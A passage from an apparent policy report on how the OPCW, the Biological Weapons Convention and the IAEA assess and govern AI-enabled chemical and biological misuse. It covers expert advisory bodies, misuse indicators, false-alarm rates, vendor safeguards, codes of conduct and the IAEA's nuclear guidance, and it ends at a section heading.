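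The group also heard from few of the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models. Google DeepMind sent a speaker, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta did not. Another Google DeepMind employee, Michael Kuiper, led the subgroup on synthesis, and one member worked for Chemical.AI, which makes synthesis-planning software. People in these jobs know the tools well but also have an interest in how the OPCW treats their industry. The OPCW published their affiliations, but evidence from a wider range of companies would have been easier to trust.

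Hotchkiss and Mousannif describe the group's analysis as purely scientific and technical, with political considerations deliberately left to the Director-General and the member states. This probably made it easier for experts from rival countries to agree. But some of the recommendations, such as pressing companies to control who uses their software, raise political questions however technically they are worded. In its summary, the group also didn't rank the recommendations or estimate their costs, so states must decide for themselves what to do first.

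Members agreed on the recommendations by consensus. Subgroup leaders presented drafts on the last day of the September meeting, and the group spent the following weeks removing duplications and conflicting language before approving the final text. Consensus gives advice more weight but doesn't show how strongly people agreed. Opinions at the meetings varied. In April, Matthew Gaunt, a chemist in the group, argued that truly predictive models of chemistry were still decades away, while Iljazi told the same meeting that general-purpose models were improving meaningfully within weeks. They were discussing different kinds of model, but the OPCW would plan differently depending on which trend it expected to matter more.

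At a UNIDIR event in August 2026, speakers with experience of scientific advice said that openly recording dissent in a final report can be legitimate and is often more useful. Dissent about AI is also worth recording because the evidence changes quickly, so readers could soon check whether the majority or the minority had been right.

### The timing problem

AI kept improving while the group worked. One way to estimate by how much is to use the time horizons measured by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. METR reported in "AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure" (November 2026) that time horizons on its largely software tasks double about every 3.6 months.

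At that rate, the time horizon grows over a period of T months by a factor of 2^(T/3.6). The group's mandate began in January 2025 and its report came out in March 2026, 14 months later. Dividing 14 by 3.6 gives about 3.9 doublings, or roughly fifteenfold growth. The same formula gives these results for other periods:

| Period | Months | Doublings | Growth in time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last full meeting to report | About 5.5 | 1.5 | About 3 times |
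| Start of mandate to report | 14 | 3.9 | About 15 times |
| Decision to form the group to report | About 20 | 5.6 | About 47 times |
| Gap between yearly reports | 12 | 3.3 | About 10 times |
| Gap between review conferences | 60 | 16.7 | About 100,000 times |

The last row is mainly a warning against extending the formula too far, since nobody knows whether the trend will continue for five years. Even the fifteenfold figure is only an illustration for the OPCW, because a time horizon 15 times as long does not make a model 15 times as dangerous. METR's tasks are also mostly in software, where a model can try something, see the result and try again within seconds, whereas chemical reactions take time, use up materials and can injure people.

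The rate may also be too fast for 2025. According to METR, the time horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models reached up to 27 hours by November 2026. That is about 4.8 doublings in 20 months, or one every 4.2 months. At that pace, the time horizon would have grown roughly tenfold during the group's 14 months. This comparison is also rough, because METR used new and harder tasks for the later figure.

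Whichever rate is right, some of the group's findings will last longer than others. Toxic chemicals will remain difficult to handle for years, but statements about what software cannot do are much less durable. In Shanghai, Ning Xia of Chemical.AI said that planning software performed well on syntheses of up to ten steps and struggled with longer ones. Anyone relying on that limit at the end of 2026 would need to test it again first.

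A faster study would only partly solve the problem, because the time horizon would still have almost quadrupled even if the group had finished in seven months. Frequent updates would help more. In April 2025 the subgroup on synthesis proposed an AI-assisted review of its technical areas, which it would update regularly for the rest of the group. The OPCW could maintain such a review permanently and publish a short note whenever an important finding no longer held.

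### The mechanism proposed for biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention has so far relied for scientific advice on occasional expert panels, visiting scientists and papers from governments. Forman, Stevance and Popovici (2025), in *Strengthening science and technology under the Biological Weapons Convention*, count only 12 states, along with the Non-Aligned Movement, that submitted papers on science and technology between the 2016 and 2022 review conferences.

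States have been discussing a permanent mechanism in a working group since 2023. Most of those that stated a preference that year wanted to combine an open body with a small committee, as the civil society network BWPP (2023) reported at the time. Forman and colleagues describe the design that resulted:

- A Review Group, open to scientists from every state party, would gather information and review scientific questions.
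- A Reporting Committee of up to 25 people, nominated from the Review Group, would turn this material into a report with recommendations.
- Temporary working groups would bring in specialists from outside the Review Group.

States would pay for the mechanism through regular contributions and voluntary donations, and the next review conference would have to renew its mandate. Committee members are meant to be chosen for their individual expertise, but CBW Events (2025) noted that states had not settled how. In August 2026, negotiators agreed on wording for the temporary groups but postponed a question about consensus (CBW Events, 2026). The mechanism still did not exist that December, when UN Secretary-General António Guterres told the convention's members that they lacked a permanent body to assess new science (*UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons*, The Brussels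 Times, 2026).

#### The trial run at Trieste

Scientists have already tried the two-part design, with AI as the subject. The InterAcademy Partnership, a network of about 150 academies, organised the exercise with the US National Academies and describes it in *Science and Technology Advisory Mechanism for the Biological Weapons Convention*. An open-ended group first met online in November 2023 to narrow the questions. A smaller group of 38 participants from 32 countries then met in Trieste, Italy, on 27 and 28 February 2024. After three briefings, they discussed how AI might help or harm both security and international cooperation in biology.

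The participants identified AI-aided protein design as immediately relevant to the convention, because someone could misuse it to design toxins, and suggested that a temporary working group study it. They also proposed a primer on AI for the member states and a continuous review of AI trends. They pointed out that turning AI's digital designs into biological material takes laboratories and skilled people. At the time, nobody had reported a concrete attempt to develop a biological weapon with AI.

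The exercise showed that scientists from many countries could agree on an account of AI within two days. It is weaker evidence that the mechanism would work in practice, because the organisers chose whom to invite, the discussions were confidential, and the participants did not try to make recommendations, on which governments would be most likely to disagree. The discussion groups in Trieste also raised many of the same points as the online meeting. A small committee would probably add more if asked a narrower question, such as what protein-design software can do now.

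#### AI as the first topic

In UNIDIR's *Panelists' Recommendations*, Cassidy Nelson proposes that states name AI and the life sciences as the mechanism's first theme in the decision that creates it. Nelson argues that the new body should not spend its first year choosing a subject, because AI models change within weeks while diplomatic cycles take years. The point about delay is a good one, but naming a theme in the founding decision would give governments one more thing to negotiate. The theme is also so broad that a first report covering all of it could repeat what the scientists said in Trieste.

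#### Grading the tools

Experts can also score individual AI tools. RAND's Risk Index Observatory grades AI-enabled biological tools, such as protein-design software, by risk. According to UNIDIR, the index is meant to identify high-risk capabilities early while avoiding blanket restrictions on research. An advisory body could use such an index between its reports, because assessors can score each new version of a tool on release and compare the score with the previous version's. This would be worthwhile only if different assessors gave the same tool similar grades, and if the tools graded as high-risk would really help someone trying to make a weapon. UNIDIR does not report evidence on either point.

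### Comparing the two designs

| | OPCW board and working groups | Proposed biological mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| Independence | Experts serve in a personal capacity; the Director-General sets up the groups | Committee members chosen for their expertise, by a method still to be settled |
| Speed | About 20 months from the decision on AI to the report | Unknown; states have yet to settle how far it must work by consensus |
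| Openness | Small groups with invited speakers; public summaries | Review Group open to scientists from all states parties |
| Reach | Advice goes to the Director-General, who has a permanent staff | Advice goes to the states parties, with a support unit of four |

The OPCW's design lets work start faster, because the Director-General can set up a group without a vote. The biological mechanism could be much slower if every topic or temporary group required consensus. It would also have no equivalent of the Director-General to shield its experts from governments, so how committee members are chosen is particularly important.

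The biological design is more open because any member state could send a scientist to the Review Group, which would help countries that cannot follow AI closely on their own. The OPCW published summaries of its group's meetings, but only nine to thirteen weeks after each one, and outsiders had little opportunity to correct the group while it was working. A sensible compromise for biology would let the committee start temporary groups by itself and give the Review Group a fixed period to comment on their drafts.

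Governments may ignore good advice under either system. Forman and colleagues observe that international advisory bodies often have little access to decision-making in national capitals and depend on delegations to take their findings home. Speakers at the UNIDIR event recommended short, accessible papers and informal briefings for diplomats. These would suit AI, because staff can revise a two-page paper much faster than a 120-page report.

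An advisory body is better judged by whether it warned of a capability before outsiders demonstrated it than by the number of its meetings and reports. The OPCW's record here is mixed, since its advisory board recommended watching AI in 2018 but held its workshop only after Urbina and colleagues had shown the danger. Another test is whether anyone acted on the advice, for example by changing a training course or paying for an exercise.

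Accuracy is harder to judge, because advisers tend to write that a technology "may" or "could" lower barriers, which is almost impossible to prove wrong. Advisers could instead estimate the probability that a tool will pass a defined, safe laboratory test by a certain date. A year later, the board could publish how many of these estimates had been right, including any false alarms. The absence of an AI-assisted attack would be much weaker evidence of the quality of the advice, since chemical and biological attacks are rare anyway.

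## Sharing information about AI misuse

Scientific advisers can describe what AI makes possible, but governments also need to know whether anyone is trying to misuse it. A treaty organisation could help by passing on warning signs of misuse, accounts of incidents and descriptions of safeguards that worked. Almost all of this information comes from outside the organisation, so what it can share depends largely on what others choose to send.

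### Who holds the information

Companies that run synthesis-planning services can see what their users ask for and, if they keep logs, how the requests change over time. Remote laboratories know which experiments their customers order. Both know which of their safeguards, such as identity checks, stopped a request. Police and customs officers learn about purchases, seizures and arrests. Intelligence services may know what a group intends, but they are the least likely to share it because doing so could expose a source. Staff in ordinary laboratories may notice missing chemicals or a colleague's unexplained work.

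The OPCW's secretariat holds declarations, inspection reports and the findings of investigations into chemical attacks. These records cover plants, chemicals and victims, but contain very little about how people use software. The secretariat would normally learn of an AI-related incident only if a state reported it.

By comparing reports from several countries, a treaty secretariat could recognise a pattern in cases that police might treat as isolated. A useful report would cover the kind of tool involved, how the case was discovered, whether anyone obtained a chemical, which safeguard worked or failed, and what the inquiry concluded. It would not need to name the user, the company or the molecule.

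### The proposed list of indicators

In Recommendation 6, the OPCW working group advised the organisation to develop a list of indicators to help authorities in member states recognise AI misuse. The first column below paraphrases the four possible indicators it named. The other two columns are illustrations.

| Possible indicator | Who might notice it | A harmless explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Someone acquires or makes scheduled or toxic chemicals, or new variants of them, without a legitimate context | Suppliers, customs, police | Genuine research with incomplete paperwork |
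| Unusual patterns of queries on a synthesis platform | The vendor | A student learning to use the software |
| Sensitive queries through an anonymised programming interface | The vendor | A drug company hiding its plans from competitors |
| Rapid development of new precursors or intermediates | The vendor or a remote laboratory | Ordinary industrial chemistry |

Most of these signs would appear inside digital services, but the group intends the list for state authorities, which usually cannot see inside those services. Either vendors must use the list too, or governments need a lawful way to get information from them. The group suggested that the secretariat hold workshops with experts from member states to draft the list. Vendors and remote laboratories should also attend, since they know what normal use looks like. When people download software and run it on their own computers, there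 may be no vendor monitoring its use, and authorities would have to rely on physical signs such as purchases.

The evidence behind the indicators is thin. The group drew partly on *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery and colleagues, 2024), a broad review of AI risks, and on the US AI Safety Institute's January 2025 draft guidance on the misuse of general-purpose models. The guidance recommends looking early for irregularities in how people gain access, unusual computing workloads and the use of remote services for sensitive tasks. Neither document is specific to chemistry. When it set out its categories, the group cited no test of how often harmless chemists show the same signs. Vendors could run such a test on past records before anyone relies on the list.

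The group's definition of misuse also includes accidents, in which a user makes a mistake, lacks expertise or does not know that the convention applies. These users need advice, while a deliberate attempt is a matter for the police. If a reporting form does not distinguish between the two, honest users and their employers will have good reason not to report accidents.

It is unclear whether work on the list has begun. Speaking for Germany at the Executive Council on 11 March 2026, Korczynski welcomed the working group's report and the creation of an AI Advisor post (*Statement of Dr. Nikolaus J. Korczynski*, 2026). The advisor would be an obvious person to organise the workshops.

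### Existing channels

The closest model for a register of AI incidents is the IAEA's Incident and Trafficking Database, which the agency has run since 1995. It covers nuclear and other radioactive material that has been lost, stolen, sold illegally or found where it should not be. States join voluntarily, and each reports through a named point of contact. If the IAEA learns of an incident from the press, it asks the state concerned to confirm it. Participating states receive the details, while the public sees only totals and trends. The agency classifies incidents as linked to trafficking or malicious use, not linked, or undetermined.

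Having states confirm reports would protect governments from rumours about AI misuse, and a category for undecided cases would let them report before an inquiry ends. The comparison with radioactive material is weaker on proof, because police can identify a recovered radioactive source by measuring it, but when they investigate a suspicious series of queries they may have only a log and a guess about the user's intentions.

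The yearly returns under the Biological Weapons Convention show how hard it is to get governments to report regularly. States agreed on these confidence-building measures in 1986 and expanded them in 1991. The forms now cover laboratories, outbreaks, vaccine plants, biodefence programmes, relevant laws and past weapons programmes. Only 113 states filed a return in 2025, the record year. The commitment is political, so a state that sends nothing faces no penalty. Governments would be more likely to complete a form on AI misuse if it were short and let them answer "nothing to report".

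Adding AI to the biological returns would also be difficult to negotiate. In August 2026, according to CBW Events, delegates in the convention's working group disagreed over how to handle proposals for updating the forms. Russia pressed for wording that would require consideration of existing proposals, including its own on military laboratories abroad. The group works by consensus and is due to report to the 2027 review conference. The one after that is in 2032.

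The OPCW has stricter rules than either of these schemes because it handles military and commercial secrets. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's Confidentiality Annex, a state can designate information it supplies as confidential. The OPCW's Policy on Confidentiality sets three levels of classification, and staff may see only what their work requires. According to the OPCW working group, the organisation can, for example, publish the total quantity of Schedule 2 chemicals traded in a year, but not how much of each chemical an individual state produces. Incident reports could be handled the same way, with totals published and details shared with governments.

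The OPCW's Confidentiality Commission meets every year and can settle disputes over breaches of confidentiality. In a speech to the commission, reposted as *Twenty Seventh Annual Meeting of the Confidentiality Commission* (2025), the Deputy Director-General said the confidentiality policy is meant both to disclose enough to demonstrate compliance and to protect what states legitimately keep secret.

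Negotiators designed these rules mainly for information that states provide about themselves. An AI report would often concern a private person, who may live in another country, and a company that has promised its customers confidentiality. The state sending the report would therefore have to specify what the OPCW may share and with whom, though a report too secret to share would be of little use to other members.

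The OPCW also has a simpler channel for general findings. Each year the Director-General sends the Executive Council a note on the organisation's contribution to fighting terrorism. This practice follows a Council decision of April 2010 and a related request in an October 2017 decision on non-state actors (OPCW, 2026). The OPCW could add a page on AI misuse to this note without creating a new institution, although a yearly document is too slow for an urgent warning.

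### Following one report

A hypothetical case shows how information might pass through these bodies and where it could stall. A company in country A sells synthesis-planning software online, and one of its customers lives in country B.

1. The company's monitoring system flags the customer because his requests about toxic compounds don't fit the research he described when he opened the account. An employee reviews the account and finds no good explanation. The report may stop here, because the company may have no legal duty to tell anyone. Its honest customers include drug companies with unpatented molecules, and they expect it to keep their queries private.

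2. The company contacts the police in country A. Privacy law may limit what it can hand over without a court order, and a small company may not know whom to call. Legislation can settle both points. European Union law, for example, already obliges sellers of certain chemicals that people could use in home-made explosives to report suspicious purchases.

3. The police ask country A's national authority whether the requests make chemical sense. They may delay this step, or restrict what the national authority can do with the answer, to protect their investigation.

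4. Country A informs country B directly, because only country B's police can question the customer. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires states to cooperate and give each other legal assistance in enforcing the ban. If the two governments distrust each other, country A may suspect that country B is behind the requests, and country B may take the message as an accusation.

5. Country A's national authority sends the OPCW a short account without names. The convention does not oblige it to report a suspicious query, and it may fear that a rival will use the account to portray its companies as careless.

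6. The secretariat compares the account with earlier ones, removes anything that could identify the people involved, and sends a summary to the other national authorities. They warn vendors in their own countries.

7. Country B finds that the customer was designing a gas detector and had described his work badly. The OPCW then has to send out a correction, or other countries will go on looking for a pattern that never meant anything.

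The warning is passed on five times between the first company and vendors in other countries. If each handover had an 80% chance of success (again an invented figure), only about a third of warnings would arrive, since 0.8^5 is roughly 0.33. Vendors could warn one another faster directly, but those warnings might not reach police or the governments of countries without large AI companies. The OPCW could improve the official route cheaply by agreeing on a standard form and asking each national authority to name a contact for these reports before any case arises.

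### Why most alerts would be false

Dangerous requests are probably very rare compared with legitimate chemistry, so even an accurate monitoring system would mostly flag innocent people. Suppose that a service receives a million queries and that ten of them are malign. Its system catches nine of the ten and raises one false alarm for every thousand harmless queries. These figures are invented, but they make the calculation easy to follow:

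- Harmless queries: 1,000,000 − 10 = 999,990
- False alarms: 999,990 ÷ 1,000 ≈ 1,000
- Total alerts: 1,000 + 9 = 1,009
- Share of alerts that are real: 9 ÷ 1,009 ≈ 0.9%, or about one in 112

The system is still useful, because an alert raises the chance that a query is malign from one in 100,000 to nearly 900 in 100,000. But a government that treated every flagged customer as a suspect would be wrong more than 99% of the time.

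The vendor can reduce false alarms by raising the threshold, the level of suspicion that triggers an alert, but it will then usually miss more real cases. The next table shows invented results for the same million queries at four threshold settings.

| Threshold | Malign queries caught, out of ten | False alarms | Alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10 | About 10,000 | 1 in 1,001 |
| Medium | 9 | About 1,000 | 1 in 112 |
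| High | 6 | About 100 | 1 in 18 |
| Very high | 3 | About 10 | 1 in 4 |

The best alert threshold depends on what happens after an alert. A low threshold may be acceptable if the user only has to confirm an affiliation. The evidence should be much stronger before a company reports a customer to the police.

Human review makes a medium threshold workable. At ten minutes each, 1,009 alerts would take one person about 168 hours, or just over four working weeks. Suppose reviewers dismiss 95% of the false alarms and keep eight of the nine real cases. That leaves 58 alerts, of which about one in seven is real. Suppose the national authority then uses purchase records and its own chemists to dismiss 45 of the remaining 50 false alarms, and keeps seven real cases. That leaves 12 alerts, most of them real. The process has then missed three of the ten malign queries in order to avoid troubling hundreds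 of innocent people.

Reviewers who see more than a hundred false alarms for each real one will also get used to dismissing alarms. Managers can insert test cases without warning to check whether reviewers still notice serious alarms.

Combining indicators could help even more. If a second indicator were as accurate as the first and entirely independent of it, requiring both would leave about eight real cases and one false alarm. Real indicators are unlikely to be that independent. A pesticide researcher who asks about one toxic structure will probably ask about many, and trigger several indicators for the same innocent reason. A physical sign, such as an unexplained purchase, would usually add more information than a second pattern in the same log.

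Raw alerts should stay with vendors, because a shared OPCW database of unreviewed alerts would consist almost entirely of innocent people's queries. Governments could also cite a large count of alerts from one country as evidence against it. The OPCW secretariat should accept only cases that a state has reviewed, along with anonymous statistics on how many alerts each indicator produced and how many proved real. The statistics could be the most valuable part, since no single vendor is likely to see enough real cases to judge an indicator well.

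### Whether published indicators would help people avoid detection

The list could tell malicious users what to avoid, but the danger depends mostly on how much detail it contains. The four categories in Recommendation 6 are already public and reveal little that a careful person could not guess. The exact number of queries that triggers an alert, or the list of structures that a filter recognises, would be much more useful to someone trying to evade detection.

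Financial regulators face a similar problem. The Financial Action Task Force, which sets international standards against money laundering, publishes general warning signs, while banks keep the settings of their monitoring systems secret. This shows that the two practices can coexist, but not that publishing the signs is harmless, since criminals still launder money and may well read the guidance.

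Restricting circulation would help protect the more detailed material, but the OPCW could not expect a document sent to 193 governments to stay secret. Members do not trust one another equally, and one, Syria, used chemical weapons after joining. Tight restrictions would also keep the list from small vendors and university laboratories, which may need it most because they have no security staff. A sensible division would put general categories in a public document, give worked examples to national authorities and vendors that have agreed to protect them, and leave thresholds and filters with the vendors that run them.

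Regular revision is the third safeguard. The OPCW working group wanted the list to be a "living resource", informed by new capabilities and by consultation with states and technical experts. Revision would work best on a fixed schedule, perhaps yearly, using vendors' statistics to identify indicators that had stopped working. A sudden fall in alerts could mean either that misuse had declined or that malicious users had learned to avoid the indicator.

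Some people will avoid monitored services by running free software on their own computers. Keeping the list secret would not prevent this, because anyone can assume that an online service keeps logs. Authorities should therefore not treat a lack of online alerts as a sign of safety, and they will still need chemical suppliers and laboratory staff to report what they see.

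## Issuing guidance and reaching AI developers

A list of warning signs helps only once someone has started misusing an AI tool. Treaty organisations can also try to persuade the companies that make these tools to build in safeguards beforehand, but they cannot require them to.

An arms-control treaty organisation can publish voluntary guidelines, encourage professions to adopt codes of conduct, or talk to companies directly. It can also address its guidance to states, which can then make it binding on companies through national law. Working through states is usually the slowest route, but it is the only one that can compel a company that refuses to cooperate.

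### Three safeguards for vendors

The OPCW working group discussed three safeguards for vendors of synthesis-planning software. It borrowed them mainly from biology, where Jaspreet Pannu and colleagues had proposed tests for risky AI models in 2025.

To verify users, the vendor confirms who a customer is and, where appropriate, their employer and purpose before opening its advanced functions to them. This deters people who want to stay anonymous, but it does little against a chemist with a real university post and bad intentions.

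Screening software blocks requests to design prohibited or especially hazardous chemicals. A filter based on the convention's schedules would be easy to write, but it would miss every dangerous molecule not listed in them. The vendor could widen the filter to cover similar structures, but some pesticides are close chemical relatives of nerve agents, so this would also obstruct agricultural research. A filter alone cannot apply the general purpose criterion, because it cannot determine from a molecule's structure what the user wants it for.

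Before releasing a new model, the vendor checks whether it gives significant help with the tasks that would matter most to a weapon-maker. If it does, the vendor can limit or withhold the functions that provide that help.

How well each safeguard works depends on how users get the software. The working group described four kinds of supply. The assessments in the table are judgements based on how each kind of supply works.

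| How users get the tool | Verifying users | Screening requests | Testing before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online service | At sign-up | On every request | Useful; the vendor can also correct the model later |
| Software installed at a company | At the sale; the employer then controls access | Only if the vendor builds in a filter | Useful; later corrections depend on the customer |
| Free software run on the user's own computer | Rarely practical | Users can remove the filter | Essential, because the developer cannot recall copies |
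| Tool built into an automated laboratory | When the customer opens an account | On every request, and again before the robots start | Useful |

Free software is the hardest case because two of the three safeguards depend on a vendor who stands between the user and the model, and free software has no such vendor. Its developers are often academics who have no compliance department and may never have heard of the Chemical Weapons Convention. To influence them, the OPCW has to reach them before they publish.

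### The vendor list

In Recommendation 4, the working group advised the secretariat to keep an up-to-date list of vendors of AI synthesis-planning tools and related chemistry software, with special attention to tools, free or commercial, that anyone can use without verification. The group said the OPCW should then try to make these vendors aware of the risks and encourage them to manage their tools actively.

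The group intended the list to show what is available and on what terms, which vendors already check users or filter requests, and where the gaps are. It would also help staff decide whom to approach first and supply material for technical exercises. The group added that a place on the list would not be an endorsement.

The recommendation leaves open who may see the list. A public list that marked the tools without checks would help anyone trying to avoid checks. The secretariat could publish only the names of vendors with good safeguards. This would give other vendors a commercial reason to improve, although readers could still guess a lot about the vendors left out. The full list is better kept inside the secretariat, with extracts for the national authorities of the countries where vendors are based.

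Keeping the list current will be more work than drawing it up. Vendors change their terms, companies buy one another, and volunteers release modified copies of free software under new names. An entry that lists a service as verifying its users is unreliable unless somebody has recently checked by trying to open an account. The secretariat could check a few dozen online services this way, but it could not track every copy of a free program.

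### Safety bodies, developers and journals

Recommendation 3 concerns ties with outside organisations, including those that work on AI safety and ethics. The group surveyed the many existing initiatives. UNESCO's 193 members adopted a recommendation on AI ethics in 2021, and governments have held summits on AI safety since 2023. A separate series of meetings deals with military AI. The United Kingdom has its AI Security Institute, Singapore has a foundation that develops testing tools, and the largest developers have the Frontier Model Forum.

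The group accepted that the OPCW cannot take part in every AI initiative, but it did not say which ones to choose. The best candidates are the bodies that test models or set the terms for testing, such as the British institute and the Frontier Model Forum, because they need chemists to judge whether a model's answer would work. Chemists have much less to contribute to general statements on AI ethics.

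The group also suggested that the OPCW could contribute to certification standards to prevent the misuse of AI in chemistry. Under such a scheme, a standards body would write the requirements, independent auditors would check vendors against them, and customers could require a certificate. The OPCW would supply chemical expertise and leave the certifying to others, which would keep the task within its mandate.

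In Recommendation 5, the group called for partnerships with AI developers, chemists, and the publishers and journals that carry their research. These partnerships are meant to start discussions between developers and arms-control experts, and to teach developers about the convention. The group observed that traditional outreach no longer reaches everyone it needs to as the biotechnology and automated-laboratory sectors grow and diversify.

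Journals have some leverage because researchers want to publish in them. An editor can ask researchers who submit a new toxicity model whether they have considered misuse, and whether they need to release the whole model with the article. In 2025 the US National Academies brought editors and professional societies together to discuss such policies for computer modelling in biology. But AI researchers often put their papers and code online before any editor has seen them, so conferences, funders and the websites that host free models may be more useful partners than journals, at least for software.

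### Contact with AI companies since 2024

In most of the recorded contact, companies briefed the OPCW. IBM, Google DeepMind and Accenture took part in the expert meeting of April 2024, according to *NGO Statement on the Intersection of Artificial Intelligence and the Chemical Weapons* (Kiyaei and Roul, 2025). IBM's Teodoro Laino spoke at the working group's first meeting a year later, and Simon See of the chip-maker NVIDIA spoke at the second in June 2025.

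At that second meeting, Google DeepMind's Michael Kuiper introduced the main language models and advised on their use (OPCW, 2025). He covered his employer's Gemini and three competitors' models: Anthropic's Claude, Meta's Llama and the Chinese model DeepSeek.

The Rabat conference of October 2024 involved a different part of industry. The OPCW's programme (2024) includes Henrik Hahn, chief digital officer of the chemical manufacturer Evonik, and a manager from the chemicals arm of Petronas. These companies use AI and can describe what it does in a plant, but they do not decide what safeguards a general-purpose model has.

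The OPCW learned something about AI from these meetings, but there is no clear public evidence that the meetings led any company to change a model, a filter or a customer check. Private evidence may exist, since companies seldom explain why they changed a safeguard.

AI companies have meanwhile been hiring their own weapons specialists. Sofi (2026), in *The World Has Arms Control Regimes*, describes an Anthropic advertisement for a policy manager for chemical weapons and high-yield explosives, which required at least five years' experience in the field, and reports a similar post at OpenAI. Sofi objects that these employees do work like that of treaty inspectors but answer only to their companies. The objection is fair, but the new posts also give the OPCW contacts who already understand chemical precursors. Having a named contact at each large developer and meeting twice a year would require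 few resources.

### Codes for chemists and biologists

Treaty bodies have more experience influencing scientists than influencing software companies. In 2015 the OPCW brought together chemists from more than 20 countries, who wrote the Hague Ethical Guidelines, a short set of principles that others can use to write their own codes of conduct. Under the guidelines, chemistry should benefit people and the environment, chemists should learn how their work could be misused, and supervisors should make sure nobody uses the laboratory for harmful purposes.

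In 2016, chemists from 18 countries drew on the guidelines to write the Global Chemists' Code of Ethics at a workshop hosted by the American Chemical Society in Kuala Lumpur. The OPCW working group cites both texts as examples of turning ethical principles into recognised guidance. This spread the ideas successfully, but only from one voluntary text to another. Both texts were written before AI could plan a synthesis. Their principles are general enough to cover it, but they contain no guidance on when a developer should verify a user or withhold a model.

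Biologists have the Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines of 2021, ten principles for scientists and their institutions on matters such as training, research management and care in publishing results. Tianjin University in China, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security in the United States and the InterAcademy Partnership developed them from an earlier Chinese proposal for a model code under the Biological Weapons Convention. China has wanted the convention's members to recognise the guidelines.

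Recognition has proved difficult. The draft report before the convention's working group in August 2026 contained a sentence acknowledging the guidelines. CBW Events records four positions from the first day of that session:

- The United States proposed deleting the sentence.
- Iran wanted the group to "take note" of the guidelines instead of acknowledging them.
- China replied that earlier drafts had used "endorse", and that "acknowledge" was as far as it could go.
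- Russia opposed the American proposal.

In diplomatic usage, endorsing a text means supporting it, acknowledging it means recognising it with some respect, and taking note of it means admitting that it exists. None of the three would have obliged any state or scientist to do anything. CBW Events does not give the American reasons. The content is unlikely to be the reason, because a leading American university helped to write it. Reluctance to give China credit for a text named after a Chinese city is a more likely explanation. The working group's final session is due to open on 7 December 2026.

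Guidance on AI could easily meet the same fate, since the United States and China are also the main rivals in AI. A code associated with one of them may lose the other's support whatever it contains. The OPCW tends to draft guidance with experts from many countries and name it after its host city, which looks sensible given this risk.

### Know-your-customer guidelines

The OPCW's recently finished guidelines on "know your customer" checks are closer to what AI vendors need. In these checks, which come from banking, a business finds out who its clients are and whether their transactions make sense. The OPCW's *Strengthening chemical security* (2025) describes a workshop on the draft guidelines in Nairobi in February 2025, where a senior Kenyan official stressed the need to know who makes chemicals, who moves them and what the end product is.

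In October 2025, the OPCW (2025) invited member states to nominate reviewers for its know-your-customer (KYC) guidelines. Candidates needed a degree in a relevant subject, experience in areas such as chemical sales, supply chains or regulation, and knowledge of customer checks. Participants at a workshop in December 2025 discussed the reviewers' suggestions. The OPCW launched the finished guidelines during the Conference's 2026 session, according to Indian Chemical News' *OPCW launches KYC guidelines to prevent diversion of chemicals for illicit use* (2026). The guidelines include practical tools for spotting risks and suspicious transactions, and were developed partly in response to the growth of online sales.

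The guidelines concern the sale of chemicals, but they are also relevant to AI. A seller who checks customers may notice a buyer whose planning software ran on a private computer, where no software vendor could see it. The questions sellers ask their customers would also suit a company that sells access to synthesis software or a remote laboratory. The OPCW could add a short annex for such companies rather than write new guidelines.

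About 21 months passed between the Nairobi workshop and the launch. That pace is reasonable for advice on selling chemicals, because the products change little. An annex on AI would need a quicker update procedure, perhaps a yearly revision by a small group of vendors and national authorities.

It is uncertain whether companies will follow the new guidelines. An online OPCW survey has asked member states whether they have used two earlier texts, the OPCW's *Indicative Guidelines for Chemical Safety and Security in Small and Medium-sized Enterprises* (2021) and a 2024 guide to carrying hazardous chemicals by road. The 2021 guidelines carry a notice that the organisation accepts no responsibility for the views in them. A government that reports having used a guideline may only have passed it on, so asking a sample of companies what they now do differently would be more informative. The survey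 also asks member states which AI issues in chemical safety and security worry them most, which should help in choosing what to write next.

### Why nuclear security guidance carries more weight

The IAEA also issues guidance that is not binding in itself, and governments take it more seriously. Its Nuclear Security Series has four levels: fundamentals, a short text on the objective and essential elements of a country's nuclear security system; recommendations on what states should do; implementing guides on how to do it; and technical guidance on details such as computer security.

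States have a large part in drafting IAEA guidance. IAEA staff and experts from member states first prepare an outline, which a committee of government representatives must approve. They then write a draft, and all member states have 120 days to comment on it. The committee also reviews the final version, so the officials who will have to apply a guide have several chances to object before it is published. For the OPCW's customer-check guidelines, the outside reviewers were individual experts rather than a standing committee of governments.

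States have further reasons to follow the guidance. The amended Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material, in force since 2016, contains binding principles on guarding nuclear material, and the guidance shows how to meet them. Supplier countries often demand similar protection before they export reactors or fuel. The IAEA also offers training and equipment to states that want to improve their security.

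A state can then ask for a review. Since 1996, the IAEA has sent teams of foreign specialists on more than 100 missions to examine how countries protect nuclear material. They read the country's laws and regulations, visit facilities, watch how guards and alarms work, and compare what they find with the convention and the guidance. Computer security can be part of the review. The team's recommendations go to the host government, which decides whether to publish them. Because the reviews are voluntary, the worst-protected sites may never be reviewed. But a review can show whether a country applies the guidance, which the OPCW's survey cannot.

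The IAEA's incident database helps it decide what guidance to publish. Counter-IED Report's *New IAEA Publication on the Security of Nuclear and Other Radioactive Material* quotes Heather Looney, an IAEA official, as saying that transport accounts for more than half of the thefts reported since 1995, so the agency has published advice on transport. The OPCW has no comparable record of AI misuse to guide its choice of subjects.

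The nuclear guidance on AI is still at an early stage and deals with a different problem. The IAEA's *Considerations for Deploying Artificial Intelligence Applications in the Nuclear Power Industry* (2025) is a 70-page guide for those who want to use AI in nuclear power plants, where adoption is mostly limited to pilot projects. According to Digital Watch's *IAEA launches initiative to protect AI in nuclear facilities*, the agency has also started a research project on protecting AI systems in these facilities against manipulation. The project will look for vulnerabilities and develop protective measures and training.

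Both efforts address the operators of nuclear plants. Former IAEA staff at a research centre in Vienna have considered what an AI developer should do to stop its model from helping a thief or saboteur. *Artificial Intelligence, Nuclear Security, and the International Legal Framework* (Nilsson, 2025) covers the legal side; Nilsson ran the agency's nuclear security office from 2002 to 2011. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Security Governance* (Lackner and Kara, 2025) covers the risks of the most advanced models. Neither paper has official status.

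### Do codes change conduct?

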